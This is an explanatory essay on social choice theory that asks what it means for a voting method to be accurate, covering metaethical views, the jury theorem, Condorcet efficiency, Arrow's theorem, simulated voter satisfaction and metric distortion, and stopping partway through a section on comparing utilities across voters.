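In 1959 about two thirds of the Swiss men who voted in a referendum opposed giving women the vote in national elections, and in 1971 about two thirds supported it. Most people today would say the first decision was wrong. What they could mean by that depends on what, if anything, makes a moral claim true, which is a question for metaethics.

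Moral realists think there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone believes. For a realist who thinks women had a right to vote in 1959, that year's Swiss referendum rejecting women's suffrage reached the wrong result, and the result would still have been wrong if every Swiss man and woman had approved of it. Realism gives accuracy its strongest meaning, because even a unanimous electorate can be wrong, but it doesn't identify the right choice.

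According to relativists, moral claims are right or wrong only relative to the standards of some community. Voters can then be mistaken if they misapply their own standards. Swiss men who believed in equal citizenship may have failed to see that it implied giving women the vote. But if Swiss standards in 1959 reserved politics for men, the result was correct by those standards, and campaigners who called it unjust were wrong until enough people came to agree with them.

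Constructivists think the right answer is what people would agree on under suitable conditions. Rawls imagines legislators who are trying to follow the principles of justice and know the general facts about their society, but nothing about their own place in it. A law is just, or at least not unjust, if most of them would favour it. Legislators who did not know their own sex would hardly deny women the vote, so by this test the men who voted to do so in 1959 were mistaken. On other questions the test may give no clear answer, and Rawls accepts that justice is indeterminate to that extent.

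Expressivists hold that moral judgments express attitudes, such as approval, rather than describe facts. On a simple version of this view, calling the 1959 vote wrong only expresses disapproval of it. The philosopher Simon Blackburn developed a subtler version, which lets an expressivist also say that the vote would have been wrong even if everyone had supported it. That statement expresses opposition to excluding women, no matter how popular the exclusion is. Such an expressivist could also call one voting method more accurate than another. But the ranking would rest on the speaker's own values, and no further evidence about the votes would oblige someone with different values to accept it.

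All four metaethical views leave room for ordinary factual mistakes. Suppose a town caps rents so that poorer families can stay, and landlords respond by selling their flats to richer buyers. The voters have failed by their own standards, because they misjudged what the cap would do.

### Can a vote track facts that people construct?

Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that a group can track the truth about normative questions even if people construct the normative facts. The facts only need to be suitably stable and independent of the procedure.

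Many constructed facts meet these conditions. Speakers' habits create the grammar of a language, but a committee that votes on whether a sentence is grammatical can still be wrong, because its vote does not change how people speak. If a community's moral standards grew out of its habits in the same way, a council could be wrong about what those standards require.

A standard that is independent of the voting method is harder to find when the right answer is whatever the voters prefer. With two options and sincere voters, majority rule is then always right by definition. With more options, a standard can be independent of one method but not of another. If E is the right winner of the 55-ballot election because it is the Condorcet winner, plurality fails a real test by electing A, but the same standard cannot test a method that always elects the Condorcet winner, because that method meets it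 by definition.

The procedure can also determine whose attitudes count. Most Swiss voters rejected women's suffrage in the 1959 referendum, but only men could vote. Defining the right answer by those voters' attitudes takes women's exclusion for granted, even though the referendum was about whether to end it.

A vote can also change the standard by which it is judged. Suppose a narrow majority closes a town centre to cars, residents come to love the quiet streets, and five years later nine in ten support the closure. If the right answer depends on residents' attitudes, the evidence that the closure was right is much stronger after the vote than before, partly because of the closure. Had the vote gone the other way, residents might have grown equally attached to driving into town. Counting only attitudes on polling day, or only those five years later, would keep the standard from shifting,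 but somebody would have to choose the date.

These cases don't refute Dietrich and Spiekermann's claim, since they require both stability and independence, and the problems arise when one is missing. But their claim is about when it makes sense to ask whether a vote tracked the truth. For a vote to have tracked the truth, the voters must also have been trying to find the right answer and been reasonably good at finding it.

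### What makes a decision correct for Goodin and Spiekermann?

Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann's *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy* (2018) applies the jury theorem to real democracies. Most of the book is about ordinary factual truths, but it also discusses what could make a political decision correct. A decision might be correct because of moral facts that hold regardless of opinion, because of the community's shared moral norms, or because it is right from the point of view of the larger part of the community. Goodin and Spiekermann are inclined to think any of these would make the jury theorem relevant to politics. The correct decision only has to be the best of the options on the agenda.

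If correctness depends on moral facts that are the same everywhere, it is hard to explain why democracies disagree so much. If two parliaments each had 601 members who judged independently and were right 55% of the time, the jury theorem implies that their majorities would disagree on less than 2% of questions. Real parliaments have reached opposite decisions on same-sex marriage, euthanasia and drugs. If two equally accurate parliaments disagreed on a third of such questions, and their errors were independent, each would be right either only about 79% of the time or about 21% of the time.

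Some disagreement among democracies may reflect different circumstances. A rich country in a slump might be right to raise public spending even if a heavily indebted one would be wrong to. Circumstances are a less convincing explanation for disagreement over whether two women may marry. Democracies have also converged on some questions, such as abolishing slavery and protecting freedom of religion. But their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, since for a long time nearly all of them also agreed on excluding women from voting.

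Shared norms and majority opinion are easier for politicians to judge, because they can read opinion polls. But many politicians vote on other grounds. Some follow their conscience, some their party, and some what they take to be the national interest. If they are answering different questions, there is no reason to treat their votes as independent estimates of one answer.

Horn's more basic objection, in *Before and After Epistemic Democracy* (2025), is that voters are not usually estimating anything. A trial jury has to decide whether the defendant did it, whereas a voter chooses the candidate they want and may sincerely want that candidate for reasons unrelated to the general good. Horn therefore separates two meanings of a correct result. In the epistemic sense, majority support is evidence that a policy really is right. In Horn's own sense, a result is correct if the procedure was fair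 and appropriate and the count was accurate, and a single vote is correct if the voter understood the rules and marked what they wanted at the time.

Horn is right that voters aren't asked to forecast the country's welfare. But many people want a candidate because they believe that candidate would govern well, so their votes express both a preference and a belief. Votes can also be evidence about a question the voters weren't asked. If most people who live near a junction want it rebuilt, that is some evidence that it is dangerous. The strength of this evidence will vary between elections, which makes it hard to apply one jury theorem to all of them.

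### Wrong decisions without a shared test

The best reason to think political choices can have right answers is that people find it very hard to stop talking as if they do. Hardly anyone who condemns the Swiss vote of 1959 means only that they dislike the result or that the count was faulty. People who change their minds about how they voted often say they were wrong before, not just that they now want something else. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, whom Horn quotes, asks why politicians would bother to argue with voters if no option were truly better. Horn answers that a campaigner can give people reasons to think they would enjoy one outcome more than another. That may explain a campaign for a swimming pool, but it seems to explain a campaign to abolish slavery poorly.

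The best reason to doubt that a political choice has a right winner apart from the vote is that reasonable people share no test of the right answer, even after long argument. Estlund assumes that some options are better than others by an objective standard. For example, he says progressive income taxes might be more just than a flat rate, but many thoughtful people believe the opposite. Rawls concedes that on economic and social policy, the most one can often say of a law is that it is not clearly unjust. He thinks violations of basic liberties are much easier to recognise, but most elections are not about clear violations such as banning a religion.

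There may still be a right answer despite this disagreement, since people can disagree about a fact for centuries. But the disagreement limits how useful the idea of a right winner is for comparing voting methods. If a supporter of flat taxes and a supporter of progressive taxes each score the same set of elections by how often the better candidate won, they may rank the methods in opposite orders, even if both do the arithmetic correctly. Neither would have much reason to accept the other's ranking.

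On some questions, the right choice may depend only on what voters prefer. According to Horn, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that counting preferences is a fairly safe way to decide whether a town should build a sports centre or a road, but not a way to decide whether capital punishment is justified. Elections for public office involve both kinds of question, because the winner will vote on the sports centre and on criminal law.

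## Could accuracy mean faithfulness to the ballots?

People who don't agree on a test for the right winner can still agree on how everyone voted. Accuracy could therefore mean, more modestly, that a method's result faithfully reflects the ballots. This definition doesn't assume that there is a right winner apart from the votes, and anyone could check the result by counting. But someone first has to define "faithfully reflects", because different methods chose five different winners from the 55 ballots, even though every ballot was counted correctly.

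### Condorcet efficiency

One popular definition of accuracy is Condorcet efficiency, the share of elections with a Condorcet winner in which the method elects that winner.

*Toward Applicable Social Choice Theory* (Chamberlin and Cohen, 1978) uses simulated elections to compare plurality, instant runoff, the Borda count and Coombs's method, which resembles instant runoff but eliminates the candidate with the most last-place rankings. In some elections, voters ranked four candidates at random. In others, voters and candidates had positions on four issues, and voters preferred the candidates closest to them. *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems* (Merrill, 1984) uses similar simulations to compare more methods.

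The table gives some of the percentages that Accurate Democracy's *Comparison of Voting Systems* reproduces from Chamberlin and Cohen's paper and a later book by Merrill. Chamberlin and Cohen's columns are for 1,000 voters, and Merrill's are for five candidates and two unrelated issues.

| | Chamberlin and Cohen: random rankings | Chamberlin and Cohen: candidates bunched near the centre | Merrill: candidates as spread out as voters | Merrill: candidates half as spread out |
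|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 69 | 27 | 61 | 27 |
| Instant runoff | 92 | 32 | 83 | 38 |
| Borda count | 89 | 85 | 89 | 86 |
| Coombs | 91 | 81 | 95 | 90 |

Instant runoff scores best in the first column and nearly worst in the second. When candidates bunch together, the one in the middle has rivals on every side, and those rivals get the first choices of the voters beyond them. The middle candidate may then be eliminated early, even though it could beat any rival head to head. The same thing happens to E on the 55 ballots, because E has the fewest first choices. A Condorcet efficiency therefore means little without a description of the electorate.

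Hansen, in *The Random Pairs Voting Rule*, used real opinions instead, turning Yahoo users' ratings of musicians into 61,566 elections. Each election had seven artists as candidates, and its voters were the 60,000 or more users who had rated all seven. Only 70 of these elections had no Condorcet winner. In the rest, plurality elected the Condorcet winner 61% of the time, score voting 77% and the Borda count 82%. Merrill's figures for seven candidates and random voters were similar, at 52% for plurality and 85% for Borda, but 36% of those elections had no Condorcet winner.

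Hansen's test is less extensive than it looks. Fewer than two million users supplied the ratings, so the average user voted in more than 1,800 of the elections. They were also rating music for themselves, not trying to agree on one artist.

Hansen's own invention, Random Pairs, scored highest, at 95%. Each voter compares only three randomly chosen pairs of artists, and the artist with the best win-loss record is elected. This approximates the comparisons that define a Condorcet winner, so it is not surprising that the method usually finds one.

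A method that compares every pair of candidates does better still. Merrill included Black's method, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. It scored 100% in every simulation because, as Accurate Democracy acknowledges, methods of this kind score 100% by definition. Condorcet efficiency can show how often other methods elect a different candidate, but it can't show that theirs is the wrong choice.

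That requires an argument that the Condorcet winner ought to win. Cuff, Kulkarni and colleagues offer one in *Voting Theory*. They think a losing candidate's withdrawal should never change the winner, and that the majority should decide between two options. The winner must then beat each rival if all the others drop out, which only a Condorcet winner can do. D fails this test on the 55 ballots. If C withdrew, E would win the Borda count by 98 to 93, even though no voter had changed their mind about D or E.

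This is a good reason to prefer E. But it depends on a view about what should matter in an election, and someone who cares more about D's higher average position may reject it.

Even a perfect score guarantees only that a method is faithful to the ballots, which may not match what voters think. Suppose four voters prefer ABC, four prefer BAC and one prefers CAB. A is the Condorcet winner. If B's four supporters vote BCA instead, they create a cycle, and Black's method falls back on the Borda count and elects B. The method has handled the ballots correctly, but most voters prefer A to B.

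### The nearest agreement

If all voters ranked the same option first, hardly anyone would dispute the winner. When they disagree, one could find the smallest change to the ballots that would produce agreement, and elect the option voters would then rank first. In *Distance Rationalization of Voting Rules*, Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko study methods of this kind, which elect the winner of one of the nearest elections with an indisputable result.

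But which election is nearest depends on how we measure change. Suppose three voters rank three options ABC and two rank them BCA. To get everyone to rank A first, two voters must change their ballots. To get everyone to rank B first, three must. If we count changed ballots, A wins, and in general this measure gives plurality rule.

Another measure counts the swaps between neighbouring options needed to put an option at the top of every ballot. Moving A to the top takes two swaps on each of the two BCA ballots, four in total. Moving B to the top takes one swap on each of the three ABC ballots, three in total, so B wins. In general, this measure gives the Borda count.

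The resulting method also depends on what counts as agreement. An election might count as settled once it has a Condorcet winner, even if voters still have different favourites. Counting the swaps needed to reach that point gives the method Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) proposed in 1876. If voters must instead agree on the whole ranking, counting swaps gives Kemeny's method.

The table applies three of these measures to the 55 ballots. The lowest number in each column wins.

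| | Ballots to change until all rank it first | Swaps until all rank it first | Swaps until it is the Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 37 | 148 | 40 |
| **B** | 43 | 119 | 20 |
| **C** | 45 | 113 | 25 |
| **D** | 46 | 84 | 1 |
| **E** | 49 | 86 | 0 |

So A, D and E can each be nearest to agreement, depending on what counts as agreement and how we measure the distance to it. Nurmi's *A Comparison of Some Distance-Based Choice Rules in Ranking Environments* traces disagreements between methods to these two choices. People who disagree about the winner can then discuss the choices instead, such as whether moving an option from last place to first should count as one change or four.

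Closeness to agreement rules out almost no voting methods unless the permitted distance measures are limited. Another version of *Distance Rationalization of Voting Rules* shows that essentially every reasonable method elects the option nearest to agreement under some definition of agreement and some measure of distance. Similarly, without the independence requirement, every method is the most accurate for some noise model.

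### Arrow's theorem

Instead of choosing a target, one could list properties that any faithful method should have and look for a method that has them all. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a short and apparently mild list is impossible to satisfy. The theorem concerns procedures that take each person's ranking of the options, with ties allowed, and produce a group ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives these five conditions:

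- The procedure works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Its result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the group ranks it higher.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences the group ranking always follows.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how each person ranks those two. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

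Arrow's theorem states that if there are more than two options, no procedure meets all five conditions.

A majority cycle shows why they conflict. When three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, no group ranking can agree with every majority. Suppose the procedure breaks the cycle by putting A above C, which only the first voter wants. By independence, it must then put A above C whenever the first voter prefers A to C and the other two prefer C to A, regardless of where each voter ranks B.

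Suppose the first voter switches to ACB, and the other two both put C first. The group must still rank A above C, and it must rank C above B because everyone does, so it must rank A above B. The other two voters could have ranked A and B either way, so by independence the first voter alone can put A above B, however the others rank them. Similar steps extend this power to every pair of options, which makes the first voter a dictator. Breaking the cycle elsewhere makes one of the other voters the dictator, and allowing ties only makes the proof longer.

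Arrow's conditions conflict only for procedures that have to handle every combination of rankings, and some sets of ballots cause no problem. Comparing the 55 voters' options in pairs, for example, gives the ranking EDCBA, with no cycle. An odd number of voters also can't produce a cycle if their preferences fit a common left–right line, so that each voter likes options less the further they are from a favourite point.

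The Borda count violates independence. If three of the nine voters with DCEBA moved C below E, E would overtake D by 137 points to 136, even though no voter had changed the order of D and E. It is debatable whether this is a fault. The political theorist Gerry Mackie, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that Ralph Nader was on the ballot in the 2000 US presidential election, so he was hardly irrelevant, in the ordinary sense, to a comparison of Bush and Gore. D's supporters could likewise say that D's 43 to 12 win over C shows broader support than E's 36 to 19.

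Arrow described the conditions as value judgments. No method can have all the properties on the list, so calling a method faithful because it has some of them means deciding that the ones it lacks matter less.

### What changes with rated ballots

Arrow's theorem is about rankings, and grades can contain more information. A voter who grades A good and B acceptable has the same ranking as one who grades A good and B terrible, but the two have expressed different opinions of B.

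With an odd number of voters, ranking options by their median grade satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. On the 55 ballots, either D or E can win with the same rankings, depending on the grades. Suppose voters grade their top two options good and the rest lower, except for one group that also grades its third choice good. If that group is the 12 voters who rank the options BEDCA, only D has a median grade of good. If it is the 18 voters who rank them ADECB, only E does.

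This escape from the theorem depends on voters meaning the same thing by each grade. If one voter's "good" is another's "acceptable", the median grade may reflect how they use words more than what they think of the options. When voters may have very different standards, an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies. Numerical ratings face a similar problem. The economist Amartya Sen proved that measuring how strongly each person holds their preferences does not avoid the impossibility unless those strengths can also be compared between people.

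Cuff and colleagues raise a practical objection. In score voting, removing a losing candidate leaves the winner unchanged as long as nobody changes any scores. But a voter whose favourite drops out would probably give the top score to someone else, so independence isn't guaranteed once voters can rescore the remaining candidates.

### Is there a popular will to report?

Riker drew a more drastic conclusion from results like Arrow's. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), Riker argued against populism, which the Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless* describes as the claims that the will of the people ought to be government policy and that people are free when their wishes are law. Riker argued that there is no such will to carry out. According to Mackie's *Plebiscitarianism against democracy* (2009), Riker held that populism is arbitrary and meaningless.

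One reason is that different methods can turn the same preferences into different results. Another is that cycles give power to whoever sets the agenda. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which three voters rank four options BDCA, ABDC and CABD. A chair has them vote on A against B, then the winner against C, then that winner against D. A beats B, C beats A, and D beats C, each by two votes to one. D wins, although all three voters prefer B to D. Someone who saw only the result might think D was the people's choice.

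Riker still thought voting was worthwhile because it lets people remove officials and so limits what officials can do, as Coleman (2002) explains in *Democracy and social choice*. Mackie thinks this defense fails. One obvious problem is that if election results are arbitrary, so is the removal of an official, and the threat of removal gives officials little reason to govern well.

In 1986 the philosopher Jules Coleman and the political scientist John Ferejohn replied to Riker by examining how voting might be justified. A proceduralist, in their account, starts from ideals that any collective decision procedure should meet, and justifies a method by properties that follow from its definition, which could include giving everyone an equal vote. A method can have these properties even if there is no popular will to measure. Or votes may be evidence about a correct answer, as Joshua Cohen proposed.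 If so, different results from different methods don't prove that there is no correct answer, just as different readings from two thermometers don't prove that the water has no temperature.

Both replies give people a reason to vote, but neither supports defining accuracy as faithfulness to the ballots. Under the first, there may be nothing for the result to be faithful to, and under the second, the result is supposed to match something other than the ballots.

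Mackie's main reply to Riker was to dispute the facts behind his argument. According to Ingham (2013), this is the most common response to Riker, and Mackie developed it in the greatest detail. If all rankings were equally likely, an election with five candidates and a very large electorate would produce a majority cycle about 25% of the time. But real voters do not rank candidates at random, and Mackie found that cycles have seldom occurred in actual elections. Cuff and colleagues found a Condorcet winner in at least 95% of the voting datasets they examined. Researchers often have to infer cycles from incomplete ballots, so the question isn't fully settled, but the evidence favours Mackie.

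*Can Populism Be Defended*, a review of the dispute, finds Mackie strong on the evidence but less convincing on the theory. One reason may be that five methods elect five different options from the 55 ballots, even though those ballots contain no cycle. The rarity of cycles therefore answers Riker's point about agendas, but not the one about conflicting methods. To answer that one, Mackie's side has to rely on how often methods agree in practice. The psychologist Michael Regenwetter and colleagues found that plurality, the Borda count and Condorcet methods agreed perfectly in a variety of real elections.

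Riker was right that the ballots need not determine one winner, but "meaningless" goes too far, because they still contain plenty of information about what people want. Whichever method the organisers use, 37 of the 55 voters rank A last and 43 prefer D to C. These facts give good grounds for objecting to A and some grounds for preferring D to C, though people could still reasonably disagree about whether D or E should win.

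### What faithfulness leaves out

Most of the methods compared here give every voter equal weight, so the result stays the same if two voters exchange ballots. Equal weight is attractive when electing a mayor, but it is a moral choice, not a fact about the ballots. In a vote on a nightclub's licence, it gives someone who lives next door no more say than someone who lives across town and never goes out.

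Rankings also don't record how strongly people feel. E beats D by 28 to 27 even if the 28 barely care and the 27 care a great deal. Arrow deliberately left out strength of preference because adding one person's satisfaction to another's seemed to him to make no sense.

A voting method can be faithful to the ballots on each issue and still leave many voters losing on most issues. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, five voters decide three yes-or-no issues by majority. Two of them vote yes, no, yes. The other three vote yes, yes, no; no, no, no; and no, yes, yes. The result is yes, no, yes, so three of the five voters each lose on two of the three issues.

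A lasting minority can do even worse. Suppose a town of 55 people votes every month on how to spend its budget, and the same 37 always outvote the same 18. Majority rule picks the Condorcet winner every time, so its Condorcet efficiency is 100%, but the 18 never get anything they want. If the town let the 18 decide every third month, roughly in line with their share of the population, Condorcet efficiency would fall to 67%.

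## Could accuracy mean the greatest satisfaction among voters?

Ranked ballots don't record how strongly voters feel. People who think strength of feeling should count often define the right winner as the option with the highest total utility, where utility is a number for how good an option is for a voter. In the 55-ballot election, any of the five options could have the highest total. Even A could, if the 18 voters who rank it first feel strongly enough.

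Ranked ballots don't show voters' utilities, so some researchers simulate voters whose utilities they know and measure how well each method does on average. Others work out the worst a method could do under any utilities that fit the ballots.

### Voter Satisfaction Efficiency

Voter Satisfaction Efficiency (VSE), the score behind the Equal Vote Coalition's percentages, is an average over many simulated elections:

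VSE = (U(elected) − U(random)) / (U(best) − U(random))

Here U(elected) is the average utility of the options the method elects, U(random) is the average utility of options picked at random, and U(best) is the average utility of the best option in each election.

Suppose three voters rate three options from 0 to 10. They rate X 10, 10 and 1; Y 9, 7 and 3; and Z 5, 5 and 5. The average ratings are 7 for X, 6.33 for Y and 5 for Z, so a random pick would average 6.11. A method that elects X scores 100%. One that elects Y scores (6.33 − 6.11) / (7 − 6.11), or 25%, and one that elects Z scores −125%.

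An older measure, Bayesian regret, is the average utility lost by not electing the best option. VSE is 1 minus the method's regret divided by the regret of a random pick. In the example, Y's regret is 0.67 and a random pick's is 0.89, which again gives 25%. On the same set of elections, the two measures always rank methods in the same order, but VSE is easier to interpret because readers don't need to know the units of utility. Both measures average the lost utility over all elections, and VSE divides only afterward, so elections in which the candidates differ greatly count for more than those in which they are almost equally good.

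Weber was already scoring methods this way in the 1970s, using a measure of "effectiveness" in *Comparison of Public Choice Systems*. Technically Exists' *Why I like STAR voting*, a blog post by a supporter of STAR, gives some of Warren D. Smith's Bayesian regret figures from 2000. With 13 honest voters, plurality had a regret of 0.331, instant runoff 0.217, approval voting 0.190, and score voting followed by a runoff, which works like STAR when voters are honest, 0.121. Electing the worst candidate every time would have given a regret of just over 2. If a random pick does about half as badly, plurality's VSE would be roughly two thirds and that of score voting with a runoff nearly 90%.

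### How to simulate an election

Wolk, Quinn and Ogren (2023), in *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction*, simulated 10,000 electorates, each with 5,001 voters and six candidates. Their program first gives every voter and candidate a position on a range of political issues, some of which matter more than others. Voters form clusters, and two voters can share a cluster on one group of issues but not on another. The researchers chose this model because simpler models seemed to produce too many majority cycles, when preferences were purely random, or too few, when voters followed a single bell-shaped spread.

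The program then works out each voter's utility for each candidate, which is higher the closer the candidate is to the voter on the issues. It next simulates an opinion poll in which voters approve any candidate who is at least 70% of the way from an average candidate to their favourite. It adds random error to the results, as in a real poll.

Each voter then fills in two kinds of ballot for every method. The honest ballot ignores the poll. For STAR, this means giving the favourite five stars and the least-liked candidate none, and spacing the others in between. The second ballot takes account of each candidate's chance of winning. Under plurality, the voter calculates p × (u − e) for each candidate and votes for the one with the highest result. Here p is the candidate's estimated chance of winning, u is the voter's utility for that candidate, and e is the utility the voter expects from the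 election as a whole. If e is 5, a favourite with a utility of 10 and a 5% chance gets 0.25, while a frontrunner with a utility of 7 and a 45% chance gets 0.9, so the voter doesn't vote for the favourite.

Finally, the program counts the ballots under each method and compares the winner with the best candidate. STAR had the highest VSE, along with Smith/Minimax, which elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Approval voting also did well when voters behaved in the way that suited it best. Using the poll raised VSE under every method where voters benefited from using it, which was every method tested except instant runoff and Smith/Minimax. This makes sense for plurality, since voters who abandon hopeless candidates stop splitting the vote. Results were broadly similar with three to twelve candidates, with more accurate polls and with other models of the voters.

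Wolk and colleagues also measured how much a strategy benefits the voter who tips the result. On their scale, 100% means that the strategy always replaces an average candidate with that voter's favourite. Voting for a frontrunner instead of one's favourite gained the voter 14% under plurality and 3% under instant runoff. The most effective strategy under STAR was to exaggerate one's scores upwards, which gained the voter 2%.

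Wolk is the executive director of the Equal Vote Coalition, which promotes STAR. But according to the paper, Quinn started these simulations before there was a serious campaign for STAR, and had hoped they would favour methods such as Majority Judgment, which compares candidates by their median grades. That makes deliberate bias less likely. However, STAR's designers used early VSE simulations to check that a scale from zero to five stars was detailed enough, so they partly designed the method to do well on this measure.

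### How much depends on the simulated voters

The table gives the range of VSE in Quinn's 2017 simulations, as reported by Technically Exists, across several mixtures of honest and strategic voters.

| | Lowest VSE | Highest VSE |
|---|---|---|
| 3-2-1 voting (ratings with a final runoff) | 91.9% | 95.1% |
| STAR | 90.9% | 97.7% |
| Approval voting | 84.1% | 95.5% |
| Instant runoff | 79.7% | 91.3% |
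| Plurality | 71.8% | 86.0% |

STAR scored 97.7% when all voters were honest and 94.1% when all were strategic. It did worst when the runner-up's supporters were strategic and the leader's supporters were honest.

John Huang's more recent simulations ranked four of these methods in the same order, but with much lower scores: 85.8% for STAR, 77.2% for approval voting, 72.5% for instant runoff and 51.5% for plurality. The order therefore seems more reliable than the percentages. A figure such as 80% accuracy for plurality would depend partly on how the researcher designed the simulated electorate.

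The Borda count's fall from about 97% to −11% in Quinn's simulations depends on how the strategic voters behave. They mostly pick two frontrunners and give one the highest possible vote and the other the lowest. Suppose there are five candidates and the voters split evenly between two frontrunners. Each frontrunner gets 4 points from half the voters and none from the rest, an average of 2. The other three candidates share the middle places, worth 3, 2 and 1 points, so they also average 2 as a group. Unless those three tie, at least one of them averages more than 2, and a candidate neither side was trying to elect wins.

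But real voters may not behave like this. Lehtinen (2007), in *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men*, simulated 201 voters and three candidates and got the opposite result. The simulated voters have only a rough idea of how the others will vote, and they vote strategically only if they expect to gain more than they risk. Voters who like their second choice almost as much as their first have less reason to rank it last than voters who dislike it. Strategic ballots therefore carry information about how strongly people feel, and the candidate with the highest total utility won more often than with sincere voting. Lehtinen's voters don't consider that others may be strategic too, which probably makes the model too optimistic. Still, the score of −11% applies to the Borda count only with one particular kind of strategic voter.

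Instant runoff's lowest scores call for similar caution. Quinn (2017), in the online discussion *Simplified VSE graph*, explained that the strategy assumed for instant runoff works best for a voter who is the only one using it, and that "normal humans would never think of the strategy". An entire electorate is therefore unlikely to use it.

### Ratings by real voters

Another way to get utilities is to ask people. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, used surveys in which Germans (from 1977 to 2008) and Americans had rated politicians. They made an election from every set of three politicians that the same people had rated, 126,637 in all, and tested 54 voting methods on them. They treated each rating as a utility and counted how often each method elected the politician with the highest total when everyone voted sincerely. They also counted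 how often no group of voters could have got a result they preferred by changing their ballots.

| | Elects the highest total | Safe from strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Score voting | 100% | 18.1% |
| Score voting, with each voter's ratings rescaled | 95.5% | 70.3% |
| Borda count | 95.4% | 62.3% |
| Approval voting | 95.4% | 71.9% |
| Condorcet-Hare | 95.2% | 98.0% |
| Instant runoff | 94.5% | 98.0% |
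| Plurality | 90.3% | 77.5% |
| A random voter's favourite | 51.8% | 100% |

Condorcet-Hare elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the instant-runoff winner otherwise. Green-Armytage and colleagues recommend it because it gives up very little satisfaction for much better protection against strategic voting. They have less of a stake in the result than the STAR campaigners do, although Green-Armytage devised one of the other methods they tested.

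Apart from score voting, the better methods are within about one percentage point of each other, and even plurality picks the best of three politicians nine times out of ten. So with three candidates and sincere voters, the choice between the better methods makes little difference to satisfaction. The American surveys gave similar results.

Score voting got 100% by definition, because the researchers used the same ratings as ballots and as utilities. It had to elect the option with the highest total, just as Condorcet methods have to score 100% on Condorcet efficiency.

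A survey from just before the 2016 US presidential election has a milder version of the same problem. More than 2,000 Americans voted by four methods and also rated, from 0 to 5, how much they honestly wanted each candidate to win. With nine candidates, Hillary Clinton won under plurality and instant runoff, Bernie Sanders won under score voting, and the two practically tied under approval voting. Researchers from the Center for Election Science and two French institutions conclude in a ProMarket article that approval and score voting captured people's honest wishes best. But the score ballot used the same scale as the honest ratings, and the center campaigns for approval voting.

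### Distortion

All these averages depend on which elections the researchers include. Distortion avoids this by measuring only the worst case. It is the largest possible ratio of voters' total dissatisfaction with the option that a method elects to their total dissatisfaction with the best option, when the method uses only the ballots. In the most popular version, voters and options have positions in some unknown space, each voter ranks the options by distance, and the total dissatisfaction with an option is the sum of its distances from the voters.

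Suppose candidates A and B are at opposite ends of a road one mile long. B's supporters, 49% of the voters, live at B's end, and the other 51% live just on A's side of the midpoint. A wins a majority vote. B's supporters are a mile from the winner and A's supporters are about half a mile away, for an average of about 0.745 miles. If B had won, the average would have been about 0.255 miles. The total distance between voters and the winner is about 2.9 times as large with A as with B.

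With two options, majority rule can never do much worse than this. Everyone who prefers A lives at least half a mile from B, which sets a minimum for the voters' total distance from B. Electing A instead adds at most one mile for each of B's supporters and nothing for A's. If a share s of the voters prefers A, the total distance from A is therefore at most 1 + 2(1 − s)/s times the total distance from B, or 3 times when the voters split evenly.

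The same formula works for any pair of options on the 55 ballots. A, the plurality winner, loses every pairing by 37 to 18, so electing A could produce as much as 5.1 times the minimum total dissatisfaction. The limit is about 3.1 for D and about 2.9 for E. These worst cases are a reason to avoid A, but D's and E's are too close to give much reason to choose one over the other.

With more options, some methods have much worse guarantees than others. The table shows the distortion of several methods, where m is the number of options.

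| | Distortion |
|---|---|
| Best possible method that uses chance | between 2.1126 and 2.1248 |
| Best possible method without chance | 3 |
| A random voter's favourite | 3 |
| Best possible method without chance that sees only pairwise totals | between 3.1828 and 3.8284 |
| Copeland (most pairwise wins) | 5 |
| Instant runoff | rises slowly, at most in proportion to log m |
| Plurality and Borda count | 2m − 1, so 9 with five options |

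Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah (2020), in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture*, proved that a method without chance can achieve 3, which earlier researchers had shown to be the lowest possible figure. Plurality Veto is a simpler method with the same guarantee. Each option starts with one point per first choice, and the voters then take points away from whichever remaining option they like least. The upper limit for methods that use chance comes from *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026). Chance helps because no arrangement of the voters is the worst case for every option at once. For instance, when voters split evenly between two options, a coin flip gives an expected total distance from the voters of at most twice the minimum.

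Lin and Wang (2026) give the figures for pairwise totals in *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules*. The figure for instant runoff comes from *Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information* (2021). Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024) give the figures for plurality, Borda and Copeland in *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*.

A method with a good worst case can still do poorly on average. Electing a random voter's favourite has a lower distortion than Copeland or the Borda count, yet in the German surveys it found the best politician only about half the time. The guarantees also assume that voters rank the options exactly by distance. Goyal and Sarmasarkar let voters make random mistakes, mostly between options at almost equal distances. In one version of their model, Copeland's distortion in large elections is at most 2, while that of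 a random voter's favourite grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options. Plurality Veto also loses its constant guarantee, and it does badly again in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026), which uses utilities instead of distances and gives Copeland and the Borda count the same upper limits. So even among researchers who want to protect voters from the worst case, the best method depends on how they model the voters.

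### Putting voters on the same scale

Adding up utilities requires deciding how much one voter's satisfaction counts compared with another's. Suppose 51 voters rate A 6 and B 5, and 49 voters rate A 0 and B 10. B wins on total ratings, by 745 to 306. But if each voter's ratings are rescaled so that their favourite gets 1 and their least favourite gets 0, A wins by 51 to 49.

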